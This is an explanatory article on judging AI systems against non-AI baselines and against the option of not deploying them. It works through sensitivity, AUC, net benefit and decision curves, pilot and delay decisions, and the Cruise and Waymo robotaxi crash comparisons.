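# Non-AI baselines and the option of not deploying in AI evaluations

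## What an AI system can be compared with

Anyone deciding whether to use an AI system needs to compare its evaluation results with a baseline. The baseline can be a simpler method, people doing the same work, current practice, or no system at all. Suppose a hospital tests a tool for a disease that 10% of its patients have, and the tool is right for 90% of them. A rule that labels every patient healthy is also right for 90%, but it finds nobody who is ill. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2022) similarly note in *Machine Learning–Based Short-Term Mortality Prediction Models for Patients With Cancer* that if 10% of patients die, an algorithm that predicts survival for everyone has an accuracy of 0.90 but no clinical use.

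### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can be high despite this failure because healthy patients outnumber ill ones. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it clears. The always-"healthy" rule has a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%.

Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, work through the example of a product with regulatory clearance in Europe and the United States. It detects incidental pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung found on a scan ordered for another reason, with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 95%. In a hospital where 3% of scanned patients have such a clot, 10,000 scans would include 300 clots, and the tool would detect 282 of them. It would also flag 485 of the 9,700 patients without a clot, so 63%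 of its alarms would be false. A rule that always answered "no clot" would be 97% accurate, compared with 95% for the tool.

Klontzas and colleagues conclude that deploying the tool in such a hospital was not advisable. They may be right, but these figures are not enough to show it. The always-"no" rule misses all 300 clots, and the value of the tool's 282 detections depends on how many of those clots radiologists would have found anyway. The calculation leaves out this counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same patients without the tool.

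Many tools produce a score instead of a yes or no. The usual measure of their performance is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and so does a rule that calls everyone healthy, since it gives every patient the same score. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) cites an outside test that found an AUC of 0.63 for the Epic Sepsis Model, an alert system in hundreds of US hospitals.

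### The baselines in order

A reviewer can consider the possible baselines roughly in order of how much effort they take to measure. Existing data are usually enough for the first two in the table, but measuring the others requires people.

| Baseline | Question for the reviewer |
|---|---|
| No system | Is the AI better than doing nothing, or than treating every case alike? |
| Simple baseline (a points score, a fixed rule, a small regression) | Does the task need AI? |
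| People unaided | How does the AI compare with what people know and notice by themselves? |
| People with ordinary tools | Does the AI add anything to search engines, reference works and existing software? |
| Usual practice | Would results improve on what the organisation achieves now? |
| People using the AI | Would the system do better alone than with a person in charge of it? |

For a medical test, having no system can mean treating nobody or treating everybody. Abdelqader and colleagues want a model to beat both on net benefit, which is correct detections minus false alarms, with the false alarms weighted by how much harm they do relative to a missed case. They also note that an AUC of 0.85 is less impressive when the existing risk score reaches 0.83 and is free. In *Evaluating artificial intelligence-enabled medical tests in cardiology*, Isaksen, Nørregaard and colleagues (2025) recommend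 that every machine-learning study include a reference model without machine learning. For yes-or-no questions they recommend logistic regression, a standard statistical formula that turns a few measurements into a probability. Where possible, it should use the same measurements from the same patients as the AI.

Comparing an AI system with people makes sense where people now do the task. Isaksen and colleagues see less point in comparing an AI with radiologists at finding structural heart abnormalities on chest X-rays, because the accepted method is for a cardiologist to read an ultrasound scan of the heart. An AI that did better than the radiologists could still be worse than the ultrasound reading patients already get.

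The result also depends on the tools people have. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, 20 clinicians worked on 302 difficult cases from published case reports. They first listed the likely diagnoses unaided. They were then randomly assigned to revise each list using either search engines and standard medical resources, or those plus AMIE, a language model built for diagnostic reasoning. The correct diagnosis was among the top ten in 33.6% of the unaided lists, 44.4% of those revised without AMIE, 51.7% of those revised with AMIE, and 59.1% of those AMIE produced alone.

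A vendor could truthfully report a lead of 25.5 percentage points over doctors. For a hospital whose doctors already have search engines and would still make the final decision, the relevant gap is 7.3 points. The model also did better by itself than the clinicians who used it, which makes the last row of the table relevant. None of these conditions matched usual practice, because the clinicians read case reports and could not examine a patient or order another test.

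Leaving usual practice out of an evaluation can make an AI system look worse than it is. In *Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network*, the better of two models found the diagnosis in 12 of 90 cases (13.3%), while clinical review had found it in only 5 (5.6%). The patients had waited a median of 7.6 years between their first symptoms and the end of their evaluation. Without the clinical figure, the model's result would look like failure.

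An AI system can also be compared with a test already in use. In a Greek emergency department, Avgerinos and colleagues compared AI-guided ultrasound with D-dimer, a common blood test for ruling out clots in the deep veins. Wadie, Zakher and colleagues (2026) report in *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* that both methods caught all six patients who had a clot. The ultrasound correctly cleared 45 of the 47 who did not, and the blood test cleared 17. The AI's advantage was therefore fewer false alarms, and six patients are far too few to establish that it catches clots as well as the blood test does.

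The same reasoning applies to harm. Only a system's marginal risk counts against it, meaning the risk it adds to what existing tools and sources already make possible.

People using an AI system are normally the group being tested, but they become the baseline when the proposal is to let the system act alone. Some recent benchmarks include this comparison under the label "human baseline". In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build AI agents for business tasks, two people attempted each task under conditions close to the model's. They could use Claude Code, a coding assistant, running Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that powered the agent. The agent did worse than the stronger human attempt on most tasks. This is evidence about what a person adds to Opus 4.8, but it doesn't show how the agent compares with people who have no AI.

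*TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of judgement in experimental research, has a stricter rule. Its 24 experts had the same Opus 4.8 coding tool as the AI systems but were not allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. Readers who see "human baseline" in a results table therefore have to check which tools the humans had. Each TasteVal task also has a deliberately weak "naive" submission that any serious attempt should beat.

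### Reference standards and older models

A reference standard is the answer that counts as correct when someone marks a test. Readers can easily mistake it for a baseline because both appear beside the AI's result in a table. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Gatekeeping in Referrals to Specialized Care* includes both. Two physicians independently judged each referral from primary care in Porto Alegre, Brazil, and settled their disagreements by discussion. Their agreed answers were the reference standard. The researchers then marked both the AI and the baseline, the human gatekeepers who do the job now, against those answers.

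A study that compares an AI only with the reference standard can show how often the AI is wrong, but not whether anyone else would be wrong less often. Wadie and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of AI with portable imaging and counted all of them as having a comparator, but in eight the only comparator was the reference standard. In *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, an expert panel agreed that trial reports should explain the chosen standard and how it relates to the care patients would otherwise receive.

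Beating an older AI model is evidence of technical progress, but both models may be worse than a nurse with a checklist. This kind of comparison has a large role in US medical device regulation. Most AI devices reach the market through the Food and Drug Administration's 510(k) route, which requires a manufacturer to show "substantial equivalence" to a device already on sale (the predicate). *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* points out that the route does not require a forward-looking test of clinical effectiveness, so a gap in the evidence for one device can pass to its successors. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, the AI devices cleared this way in 2024 relied on 141 different primary predicates, of which 91 (64.5%) were themselves AI devices. Comparison with an older model is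 useful for a deployment decision when the hospital already uses that model, because the model is then part of usual practice.

Researchers also use "baseline" loosely for a measurement of the same people before they get the AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against substituting this measurement for a control group of people who do not get the AI. People may improve between two measurements for other reasons, such as practice.

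### Randomised trials and effect sizes

A randomised trial assigns people at random to use the AI or join a control group, so the groups should otherwise be alike on average. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, half of the 68 students used a language model. They gave the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the control group, a difference (or effect size) of 45 percentage points.

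Doctors with ordinary tools are a harder baseline to beat. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with conventional resources, and half of them also had GPT-4. The median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without. The data were reasonably compatible with anything from GPT-4 lowering scores by 4 points to raising them by 8 (the 95% confidence interval). In a second trial, 92 physicians answered questions about managing patients, and GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case. GPT-4 is several generations old, so neither result is a guide to what current models would add.

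To compare trials that use different scales, researchers divide the difference between the group averages by the standard deviation of individual scores and call the result *d* or *g*. In trials of therapy chatbots for depression, a negative value means the chatbot group had fewer symptoms than the control group. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* reports *d* = −0.53 in trials where the control group had self-help books and −0.19 where it was on a waiting list. The difference between chatbots and conventional care was not statistically significant.

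The first two results are the reverse of what one would expect, since a book ought to help more than waiting. But their order is uncertain, because the three groups had only five, three and two trials. Another meta-analysis, *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, found no significant difference in effect between trials with active controls (*g* = −0.60) and those with passive controls (−0.49). The lack of an effect against conventional care is just as uncertain, since it comes from only two trials.

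### Counting how often evaluators use baselines

Reviews that count these comparisons draw on different sets of studies. Lu and colleagues found that 5 of 15 studies of cancer mortality models compared machine learning with a statistical model. Wadie and colleagues found a standard-of-care comparison in 2 of 20 studies. In *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*, 40 of 56 cancer studies compared the AI with clinicians, 15 with established clinical tools and one with both. That review looked for algorithms with evidence of clinical usefulness, which helps explain why all 56 studies included a comparison.

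These proportions cannot be averaged into a general rate because each has a different denominator. A high figure may also reflect how the reviewers chose their studies more than what researchers in the field usually do.

### The options between deployment and refusal

In a deployment review, an organisation decides whether to put an AI system into use. It can adopt the system for routine use; pilot it at a few sites for a fixed period, with measurement throughout; restrict it to certain users or tasks; delay until specified evidence arrives; or refuse it and either keep its present method or choose another. Delay and refusal are both forms of non-deployment, but a delay commits someone to collecting the missing evidence.

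Wadie and colleagues judge that the evidence on AI with portable imaging supports pilots but not widespread deployment, because 14 of the 20 studies they reviewed had a high or very high risk of bias and none measured patients' health outcomes. Abdelqader and colleagues would set requirements by task, allowing AI-drafted patient leaflets under ordinary professional review, requiring local validation and human checks for risk alerts, and ruling out autonomous diagnosis and prescribing without formal evidence and governance.

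A hospital that delays deployment can still test the system by running it silently on live cases, with the output hidden from clinicians. *High Time for Pathology AI* explains that this can measure accuracy, speed and reliability. A silent run cannot directly show that the tool saves time, because nobody acts on the output.

Long delays also occur with non-AI tools. Isaksen and colleagues trace the history of CHADS₂, a simple points score for stroke risk in people with an irregular heartbeat. The score appeared in 2001, and the 2006 treatment guidelines quoted it but did not recommend using it to guide treatment. Guidelines first recommended basing treatment on a revised version in 2014, after extensive validation.

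A decision not to deploy may be right at one site but not at another, because the share of alarms that are false depends on how common the condition is. At a prevalence of 3%, 63% of the embolism tool's alarms are false, but if half the patients had a clot, only about 5% would be. Not deploying also leaves the current method's errors in place. Cao and colleagues, whose study is in the review by Wadie and colleagues, compared an AI with local radiologists on chest X-rays in Chinese township health centres. The radiologists caught 25 of 76 tuberculosis cases and the AI caught 70. Among 3,629 people without the disease, the radiologists raised 25 false alarms and the AI raised 198. The study has a very high risk of bias, but if its numbers held, not using the AI would mean 45 more missed cases and 173 fewer false alarms.

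## How to calculate benefit and risk against the alternatives

An AI system's incremental value to an organisation is the expected outcome of using it minus the expected outcome of the best available alternative. An expected outcome is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Incremental value can be negative even for a system that works well.

Suppose an AI tool makes 40 serious errors in every 10,000 cases. A hospital that sees only this figure may refuse the tool. But if its staff now make 60 such errors, refusing the tool means 20 more serious errors per 10,000 cases. If a checklist would bring the staff down to 35, the tool is the worse choice, because it would lead to five more errors than the checklist. Leaving out the staff's current error rate therefore makes the tool look worse than it is, while leaving out the checklist makes it look better.

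The alternative has to be one the organisation could realistically adopt. If nobody will pay for the checklist or fill it in, the right baseline is still the 60 errors made under usual practice. But a vendor has little reason to test a checklist, so the reviewer may have to ask about it.

Subtraction is enough when both options make the same kind of error. When the errors differ, as they often do, the comparison also depends on how much harm each kind does relative to the other. In the Chinese chest X-ray study, the AI missed 45 fewer cases but raised 173 more false alarms, so it is the better option only if a missed case does more than 3.8 times as much harm as a false alarm.

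### Net benefit

Patients and doctors already have to decide how high the risk of disease must be before treatment is worthwhile. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) uses this risk, the threshold probability, to set the exchange rate. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer, which is a threshold of 10%. Nine of the ten biopsies would be unnecessary, so the doctor is treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

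The formula for net benefit uses the same trade-off:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP (true positives) is the number of ill patients the test flags, FP (false positives) is the number of healthy patients it flags, n is the number of patients, and p is the threshold probability. Treating no one always scores 0, since it produces no true or false positives. "Treating" can mean any action that follows a positive result, including a further test.

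In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients are ill and the threshold p is 20%. p/(1 − p) is therefore 0.25, so four false alarms cancel out one detection. The AI has a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, while a simple points score has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 82%.

| Option | Ill patients flagged | Healthy patients flagged | Calculation | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 80 | 180 | 0.080 − 0.180 × 0.25 | 0.035 |
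| Simple score | 75 | 162 | 0.075 − 0.162 × 0.25 | 0.0345 |
| Treat everyone | 100 | 900 | 0.100 − 0.900 × 0.25 | −0.125 |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 | 0 |

Compared with doing nothing, the AI is as good as a test that finds 35 ill patients per 1,000 and raises no false alarms. The simple score provides most of that benefit. The AI finds five more ill patients per 1,000 than the score does, but its 18 extra false alarms cancel out 4.5 of those detections. Its net gain over the score is 0.5 detections per 1,000 patients, or one per 2,000.

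Vickers and colleagues point out that in theory any gain is worth having, but the formula leaves out the time and effort of running a model. They describe a correction called test harm. The evaluator decides the maximum number of patients it would be acceptable to test to find one case if the test were perfect. The test harm is one divided by that number, and the evaluator subtracts it from the model's result. If a hospital would run the AI on at most 1,000 patients per case found, the test harm is 0.001. The AI's result falls to 0.034, below the simple score's 0.0345 if the simple score takes no effort to calculate.

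Where doctors now treat everyone, the useful figure is the number of unnecessary treatments avoided. The AI would spare 720 healthy patients but miss 20 ill ones. At four to one, those misses cancel out 80 of the avoided treatments, leaving 640 per 1,000 patients. The choice of unit can also make a small advantage look larger. *Decision curve analysis revisited* points out that the size of the gap between two models depends on whether the calculation counts treated or untreated patients, although the better model stays the same. In the worked example, the AI's lead over the simple score is 0.5 net detections per 1,000 patients, which is equivalent to two avoided treatments.

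A decision curve plots net benefit against a range of thresholds. The best option can change several times along it, as it does in the same example when only the threshold varies:

| Threshold | AI, per 1,000 patients | Simple score | Treat everyone | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 76.3 | 71.7 | 81.6 | Treat everyone |
| 10% | 60.0 | 57.0 | 0 | AI |
| 20% | 35.0 | 34.5 | −125.0 | AI |
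| 25% | 20.0 | 21.0 | −200.0 | Simple score |
| 35% | −16.9 | −12.2 | −384.6 | Treat no one |

Evaluators should agree on a reasonable range of thresholds before they look at the results. Vickers and colleagues cap the range at 20% for prostate biopsy, because they think it unreasonable to require a higher risk of cancer before accepting a biopsy. They also warn against the common mistake of finding the range where a model does best and then advising doctors to use those thresholds.

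*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) explains net benefit through the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are true. A tool beats treating no one when this share is higher than the threshold. In the worked example, 80 of the AI's 260 alarms (31%) are true, so its net benefit is below zero at a threshold of 35%.

For the embolism tool that Klontzas and colleagues advised against, 37% of alarms were true. If a radiologist only has to look at the scan again after an alarm, a hospital would probably accept a threshold far below 37%, and using the tool would then be better than ignoring every scan. This comparison doesn't show what the tool adds to the radiologists' own reading.

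Most models produce a risk estimate, and net benefit can show when those estimates are too high or too low, even if the AUC cannot. Dividing every predicted risk by ten would not change the AUC, because the patients would stay in the same order, but a patient with a 40% risk of cancer would be told 4% and might decline a biopsy. Vickers and colleagues cite a real prostate model that underestimated the risk of cancer and so did worse than performing a biopsy on every man with a raised blood marker.

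Recent evaluations also show why a model has to beat both treating everyone and treating no one. The model in *Machine Learning Stratification of Periodontal and Cerebrovascular Disease Status* generally did better than treating everyone, but at several thresholds it was little better than treating no one. *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026) reports mostly modest differences between methods on several medical datasets. On the Framingham data, the two best methods reached a net benefit of about 0.020, or 20 net detections per 1,000 patients. On two other datasets, the models were of limited use for guiding decisions.

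It is harder to establish how often researchers make these comparisons. Vickers and colleagues found 95 papers from 2017 in a PubMed search for "decision curve analysis", but they did not count the prediction studies that left the method out, so the figure doesn't show what share of studies used it. Newer reporting guidelines, including TRIPOD+AI for prediction models, recommend or at least mention the method.

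### When the decision-maker's interests differ from the patients'

Net benefit counts what happens to patients, but a hospital also has to consider lawsuits, publicity and its own reputation. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, add these to the calculation. They use invented numbers for a radiologist who reads scans for cancer, and sort the cases by what she would decide with and without AI. For every 1,000 patients, their figures are:

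| Patients | Right either way | Right only with AI | Wrong only with AI | Wrong either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 with cancer | 135 | 25 | 10 | 30 |
| 800 without cancer | 550 | 90 | 70 | 90 |

With the AI, the radiologist finds 160 cancers instead of 145 and raises 160 false alarms instead of 180. She does better on both counts, so using the AI has a higher net benefit at every threshold. However, with the AI she misses cancer in ten patients whose cancer she would have found by herself.

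Lehner and Yeo give each outcome a value for the medical facility: 2 for finding a cancer, −10 for missing one, −1 for a false alarm and 1 for correctly clearing a patient. The average value per patient is 0.400 with the AI and 0.18 without it.

They then add the consequences of having used AI. If a review concludes that the radiologist missed a cancer because of the AI, the facility loses a further 30. A missed cancer often leads to a review, so they put the chance of such a finding at 80%. A cancer found thanks to the AI would bring the facility 5 in good publicity, but the chance that anyone documents it is only 1%, because hospitals have little reason to investigate correct diagnoses.

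AI-caused misses make up 1% of all cases, so they lower the average with AI by 0.01 × 0.8 × 30 = 0.24 per patient. The other effects of blame and credit together lower it by only 0.00825. The average falls from 0.400 to 0.15175, which is less than the 0.18 the facility gets without AI.

Given these figures, refusing the AI is rational for the facility, but small changes would reverse this. Using the AI would be the better choice if the penalty were 26 instead of 30, or if the chance of discovery were 70% instead of 80%. If reviewers discovered the cancers found thanks to AI as often as those missed because of it, the average would be about 0.25. The facility's preference therefore depends heavily on the difference in how often people notice the two kinds of case.

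For patients, this is a distortion, because the calculation has already counted the harm of a missed cancer and a patient is no worse off when the facility also gets the blame. The numbers may also count some of the facility's costs twice, since malpractice claims contribute to both the −10 and the −30. A reviewer acting for patients should leave the blame out of the estimate of clinical benefit and report it separately as an obstacle to adoption. Blame can still affect patients indirectly, for instance if a scandal would end the use of a helpful tool.

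Asking clinicians how they would have done without the AI is a poor way to fill in such a table. Experts tend to overrate their accuracy, and once they know about an error, they may wrongly believe they would have avoided it. Lehner and Yeo cite a malpractice case in which the defence argued that a tumour was visible only to someone who already knew where to look. The patient's side still won more than $800,000. Measuring clinicians' unaided performance is safer, but a radiologist who has seen the AI's answer can't then give an unaided reading of the same scan. She has to record her reading first, or different radiologists have to read the scans with and without the AI.

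A hospital can also change how it uses the tool. Lehner and Yeo simulated several arrangements and scored outcomes against an unaided radiologist, set at 0. When the radiologist accepted every AI answer, outcomes improved by about 0.04. When the AI decided only the cases where it was confident, roughly 65% of them, and the radiologist decided the rest, outcomes improved by up to 0.078. Both arrangements were unattractive to the facility once blame was counted. When the radiologist accepted the AI's confident findings of cancer but ignored all its negative readings, outcomes improved by up to 0.066 and the penalty from blame was close to zero.

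The last arrangement gives up about 15% of the best possible improvement, and the radiologist still has to read every scan that the AI does not confidently flag as cancer. But it would be better for patients than not using the tool. The simulations depend on 42 adjustable settings, so they are better for suggesting arrangements to test than for predicting results at a particular hospital.

Running old and new systems side by side can help people find errors in both, rather than mainly in the new one. Lehner and Yeo consider replacing COMPAS, a score that US courts and parole boards use to predict reoffending, with a more accurate one. If someone released under the new score committed a serious crime, critics could check whether COMPAS would have advised against parole. But nobody would learn about the crimes the new score had prevented. If parole boards received both scores, the public could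 also discover cases in which COMPAS had wrongly favoured release.

### Cruise, Waymo and the choice of human baseline

Lehner and Yeo's main real-world example is Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect her underneath, and it then pulled over, dragging her more than 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Three days later, Hull and Welch (2023) reported in *GM’s Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles* that Cruise had stopped its driverless fleet everywhere.

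Lehner and Yeo argue that a single error no human driver would have made overrode a considerable safety benefit. About a week before the crash, Cruise estimated in a PR Newswire release, *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco*, that compared with human ride-hail drivers, its cars had 65% fewer collisions overall and 94% fewer in which they were the main cause.

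The case is weaker evidence for their argument than it first appears. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gave several grounds for the suspension in its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), including that the vehicles were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to The Drive, the DMV complained in its letter to Cruise that the company had at first not supplied the footage of the dragging. In 2024, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced that Cruise had admitted filing a false report with the federal road safety regulator and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. A regulator that cannot trust a company's account of a crash has reason to doubt its other safety figures too.

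The 94% figure also rests on very few crashes. Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* reports 64.9 crashes per million miles, based on 5.6 million miles of human driving in San Francisco between 2016 and 2018. Cruise assumed the human driver was the main cause of half of them, which gives about 32 per million. A rate 94% lower is about two crashes per million miles. Cruise had only recently completed its first million driverless miles, so one more such crash would have raised its rate by half.

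A million miles is also too short a distance for measuring serious injuries. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, uses a benchmark of 0.39 serious-injury crashes per million miles for human drivers in San Francisco. At that rate, human drivers would average fewer than one such crash over the distance Cruise's cars drove. It was therefore impossible to tell from Cruise's record whether its cars caused more or fewer serious injuries than human drivers would have.

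Waymo's own evidence is much stronger. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, which amounts to 841 fewer crashes over the whole distance. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the rates were 0.01 and 0.21, which amounts to 55 fewer crashes.

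These results depend on how Waymo builds the human baseline. The baseline includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo uses, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would still be about 74%, down from 82%.

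*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes an independent comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covering about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind a person would report to the police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher. The exact percentages are uncertain because the researchers had to judge from written descriptions which crashes a person would have reported. They could not calculate a rate for Cruise because it had not provided its mileage.

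Both comparisons use all human drivers as the baseline, including drunk and tired ones. That baseline suits a city that wants to know how Waymo affects current road safety. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver in a new car needs a different one. Waymo says no public data exist for comparing it with taxi and ride-hail drivers across a wide range of crash types. Cruise's ride-hail baseline was closer to what a passenger would otherwise use, but Cruise had far too few driverless miles for the comparison.

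Jonathan Adkins of the Governors Highway Safety Association, quoted by Smart Cities Dive, argues that regulators should judge driverless cars on data from millions of miles, not on "a single viral video". This is a sound way to estimate average risk, but one crash can also reveal a repairable defect. The best available alternative may then be the same car with the defect fixed. Even if Cruise's cars were safer than human drivers on average, a short suspension to make sure they could detect a person underneath might have been better than letting them continue or banning them.

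### When to delay or run a pilot

Vickers et al. (2023) argue that someone who must choose today should take the option with the best expected outcome, even if its advantage is not statistically significant. If one bus route home takes 30 minutes on average and another takes 35, a person in a hurry should take the first. But a hospital considering an AI system can often wait for more evidence, and then uncertainty affects the decision. They recommend estimating the value of information, which is how much better the decision would be, on average, with more data.

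Suppose a system has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −20, compared with the best alternative. Deploying it irreversibly has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and refusing it is worth 0. Running a pilot first lowers the value by 1 but reveals which case holds, so the organisation can deploy the system only if it is better than the alternative. The pilot has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5, which makes it the best option even though immediate deployment is worse than refusal.

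Waiting also delays the benefits of a good system. If those benefits would have built up evenly over five years and the pilot takes one year, a good system is worth 8 instead of 10 after the pilot. The pilot's value falls from 5 to 3.8, which is still better than refusing. But if the chance that the system is good were 90%, immediate deployment would be worth 7 and the pilot 6.2, so the organisation should deploy without waiting.

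The ability to withdraw a system changes the calculation again. With the original 60% chance, suppose the hospital deploys at once, monitors the results and can withdraw a bad system after one year of the five. If the harm also builds up evenly, a bad system does 4 units of harm instead of 20. Immediate deployment is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 4 = 4.4, more than the 3.8 from a year-long pilot. This result holds only if monitoring can detect the harm within the year and the harm stops when the hospital withdraws the system. The harm could continue if, for example, staff had lost the skills needed to go back to the old method.

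Waiting to deploy can do a lot of harm. Waymo estimated that its cars, when they were driving just over 4 million miles a week, prevented about one serious-injury crash every eight days. At that rate, a one-year suspension would mean about 46 more such crashes. This figure assumes that average human drivers would drive the same distance instead, and it would be lower if some passengers took a bus or stayed at home.

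A pilot is worth running only if it can detect the outcome that would change the decision. Suppose the pilot in the example always leads to approval of a good system but detects a bad one only 30% of the time. Its expected value falls from 5 to −0.6, which is worse than refusing without a pilot. To do better than refusal, it must detect a bad system more than 37.5% of the time.

Serious errors are usually rare, so small pilots are likely to fail this test. In 1,000 cases, the tool from the beginning of this section would make about four serious errors and the checklist three or four. Distinguishing 40 errors per 10,000 cases from 60 would take about 19,500 cases per group, according to a standard sample-size calculation with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. Distinguishing 40 from 35 would take about 235,000 per group. A hospital could use fewer cases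 by running both methods on the same patients, or by measuring more frequent errors that tend to precede the serious ones. The second approach is safe only if the frequent errors predict the serious ones.

Collecting more data on usual practice doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from a small pilot. An earlier Waymo sample, for example, had 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million driverless miles. Once the human comparison covered more than 100 million miles, adding billions more barely reduced the uncertainty, because most of what remained came from the small number of Waymo crashes.

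## Checking the system against a simple rule or statistical model

An AI system's lead over a simple baseline depends heavily on which baseline the evaluator picks. *Artificial intelligence for venous thromboembolism risk stratification in surgical patients* (Shah, Gadelrab and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 34 studies of AI that predicts blood clots after surgery. In one study of 13,500 US spinal patients, the AI had an AUC of 0.716, compared with 0.709 for a logistic regression and 0.515 for the Charlson index, a score for a patient's other illnesses. The AI therefore led the Charlson index by 0.201 but the logistic regression by only 0.007.

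### How to run a fair comparison

The evaluator should start with the strongest simple method that people in the field already use. For clots after surgery, this is usually the Caprini score, which adds up points for risk factors such as age, cancer and previous clots. Fitting a regression to the AI's own data is also useful. If the AI beats the Caprini score but only matches the regression, the hospital has a reason to replace the score, but it doesn't need AI to do so.

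The baseline should get the same data as the AI and a similar amount of work. For a regression, that work includes checking whether risk rises along a curve instead of a straight line, and whether some factors matter more in combination. It can also include tuning a penalty that keeps the regression from fitting chance patterns. Researchers often skip this work. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) examined 71 clinical studies that compared logistic regression with machine learning. Only seven looked for curved relationships in the regression, and 63 did not mention combinations of factors.

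Both methods then make predictions for the same patients, whose records were not used to build either one. Patients from a later period or another hospital are best. The evaluator should fix all settings before looking at these cases.

The last step is to report the difference between the two methods with its uncertainty. Suppose an AI and a simple rule are tested on the same 1,000 cases, and the AI is right in 850 and the rule in 830. If only the AI is right in 40 cases and only the rule in 20, the AI's lead is 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 3.5. If each method had been tested on a different set of 1,000 cases, the interval would run from about −1.2 to 5.2, and the lead could easily be due to chance. Using the same cases narrows the interval because both methods get many of the same cases right or wrong.

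Besides AUC, the evaluator should compare the two methods' net benefit and the accuracy of their risk estimates (calibration). Only 12 of the 34 clot studies reported calibration.

### How shortcuts inflate the AI's lead

An AI can appear better than an equally good baseline if only the AI has been tuned. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a model, all with a true AUC of 0.80, and chance shifts each measured AUC by about 0.02. If the shifts are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 0.84 on average, while an equally good baseline tested only once will average about 0.80. The effect is smaller when all the versions are tested on the same cases, because their scores tend to rise and fall together. The developer can avoid the problem by choosing the version on one set of cases and reporting its result on another.

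A baseline can also be poor because it is unsuited to the task. One study of blood clots compared a neural network with the ASA class, a grade of general health that anaesthetists assign before surgery. The network had an AUC of 0.656, while the ASA class had an AUC of 0.397, which is worse than guessing. Reversing the order of the ASA classes would have raised the baseline's AUC to 0.603 and cut the network's lead from 0.259 to 0.053.

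When an AI system and its baseline use different data, the AI's lead combines the value of the AI with the value of the extra information. *Artificial intelligence for patent ductus arteriosus* (Long, Uden and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of AI for this condition, in which a blood vessel near the heart fails to close after birth. In one study, Sharma and colleagues predicted whether drugs would close the vessel. A neural network that used heart ultrasound and records from around the time of birth had an AUC of 0.82, while a logistic regression that used only the records had 0.66. A random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, reached 0.74 on the same records, closing half the gap without ultrasound. A fairer comparison would also have given the regression measurements that cardiologists already take from the scan, such as the width of the vessel.

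Leakage occurs when information about the answers gets into the data used to build or run a model. For example, the data for a model that predicts clots might include a drug that doctors prescribed after finding the clot. A points score that uses only facts known before surgery cannot benefit from this, so the leak raises only the AI's result.

Leakage can also be less obvious. In 48 of the 71 studies that Christodoulou and colleagues examined, the method of testing was biased or unclear, often because researchers had chosen variables or settings using all the data, including the test cases. This tends to favour flexible models, which have more settings to adjust. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) lists leakage among the common problems in science that uses machine learning, and cites a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan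 that gathered evidence of reproducibility problems in 294 articles from 17 fields.

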